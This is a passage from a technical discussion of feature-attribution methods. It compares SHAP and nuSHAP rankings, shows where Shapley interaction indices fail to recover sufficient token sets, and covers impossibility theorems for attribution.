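Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap of the top five inputs was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, about 0.7 for another small dataset, and zero for the digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is a better description of the digit results than of the iris results, where the overlap was high. The comparison shows that changing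 the value function changes the ranking, sometimes completely. It doesn't show which ranking is more useful, unless the user has already chosen sufficiency as the criterion.

### What carries over to interaction indices

The criticism applies to interaction scores too. In the example with averages, STII at k = 2 gives 0.25 to input 1, 0.5 to input 2 and −0.5 to the pair. Input 1, the relevant one, no longer has a score of zero, because the two effects that cancelled now appear separately. But input 2, which is irrelevant, still has a larger score than input 1.

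The disagreement does not require averaging either. For example, a decision about ablated text might hold if a is present, or if exactly one of b and c is. Token a is then sufficient alone, while b and c belong to no minimal sufficient set. But STII gives each of the three tokens a single-token score of 1, and gives the pair bc a score of −4/3. The disagreement arises because v is not monotone, as adding c to b undoes the decision.

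This repair only partly works for interaction scores. Once v records sufficiency, an irrelevant token never changes it, so by the dummy axiom every set containing that token scores zero under STII, SII, the Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap. A nonzero score therefore means that every token in the set is relevant, but a set of relevant tokens can also score zero, as "superb, brilliant" does in the four-word review.

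STII scores at k = 2 can still identify the relevant tokens. Baniecki and colleagues prove that a token's Shapley value equals its single score plus half the sum of its pair scores. With the repaired value function, this value is positive for every relevant token and zero for every other token.

So the repaired scores can identify the tokens that matter but not the sets they form. "All three" and "at least two" are both monotone, so the repair leaves them unchanged and their STII scores remain identical. The claim that every fault comes from the value function may hold for the faults the group lists, but not for this failure to recover sets.

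Létoffé and colleagues also prove that Shapley values are the same whether v records sufficient sets or breaking sets, but this result too fails for STII. For the decision "all three", the breaking version is 1 whenever the analyst ablates at least one token. The Shapley values are 1/3 in both versions, but the STII scores change from 0 to 1 for single tokens and from 1/3 to −2/3 for pairs. SII keeps its single scores and only reverses the sign of its pair scores, from 1/2 to −1/2. An analyst who uses STII must therefore choose whether to explain what secures a decision or what breaks it.

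### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove a broader negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, without relying on minimal sets. It applies to methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores are linear in the model and add up to the total change in output. For reasonably rich classes of model, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for example how its output responds to changes near the given input. They also point out that running the model repeatedly can answer a specific question about its behavior better than many attribution methods can.

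Their theorems concern scores for single inputs, so they don't apply directly to pair scores. But STII is also linear and adds up to the total change, and a similar failure is easy to construct. Suppose the scores for a ten-token text come from one of two equally likely models. One model needs all ten tokens to reach its decision, and the other needs at least two, no matter which. Every STII score at k = 2 is the same for both models, so any rule that predicts from the scores alone whether ablating one token would change the decision gives the same answer for both and is right half the time. Running the model once with one token ablated shows whether the decision changes.
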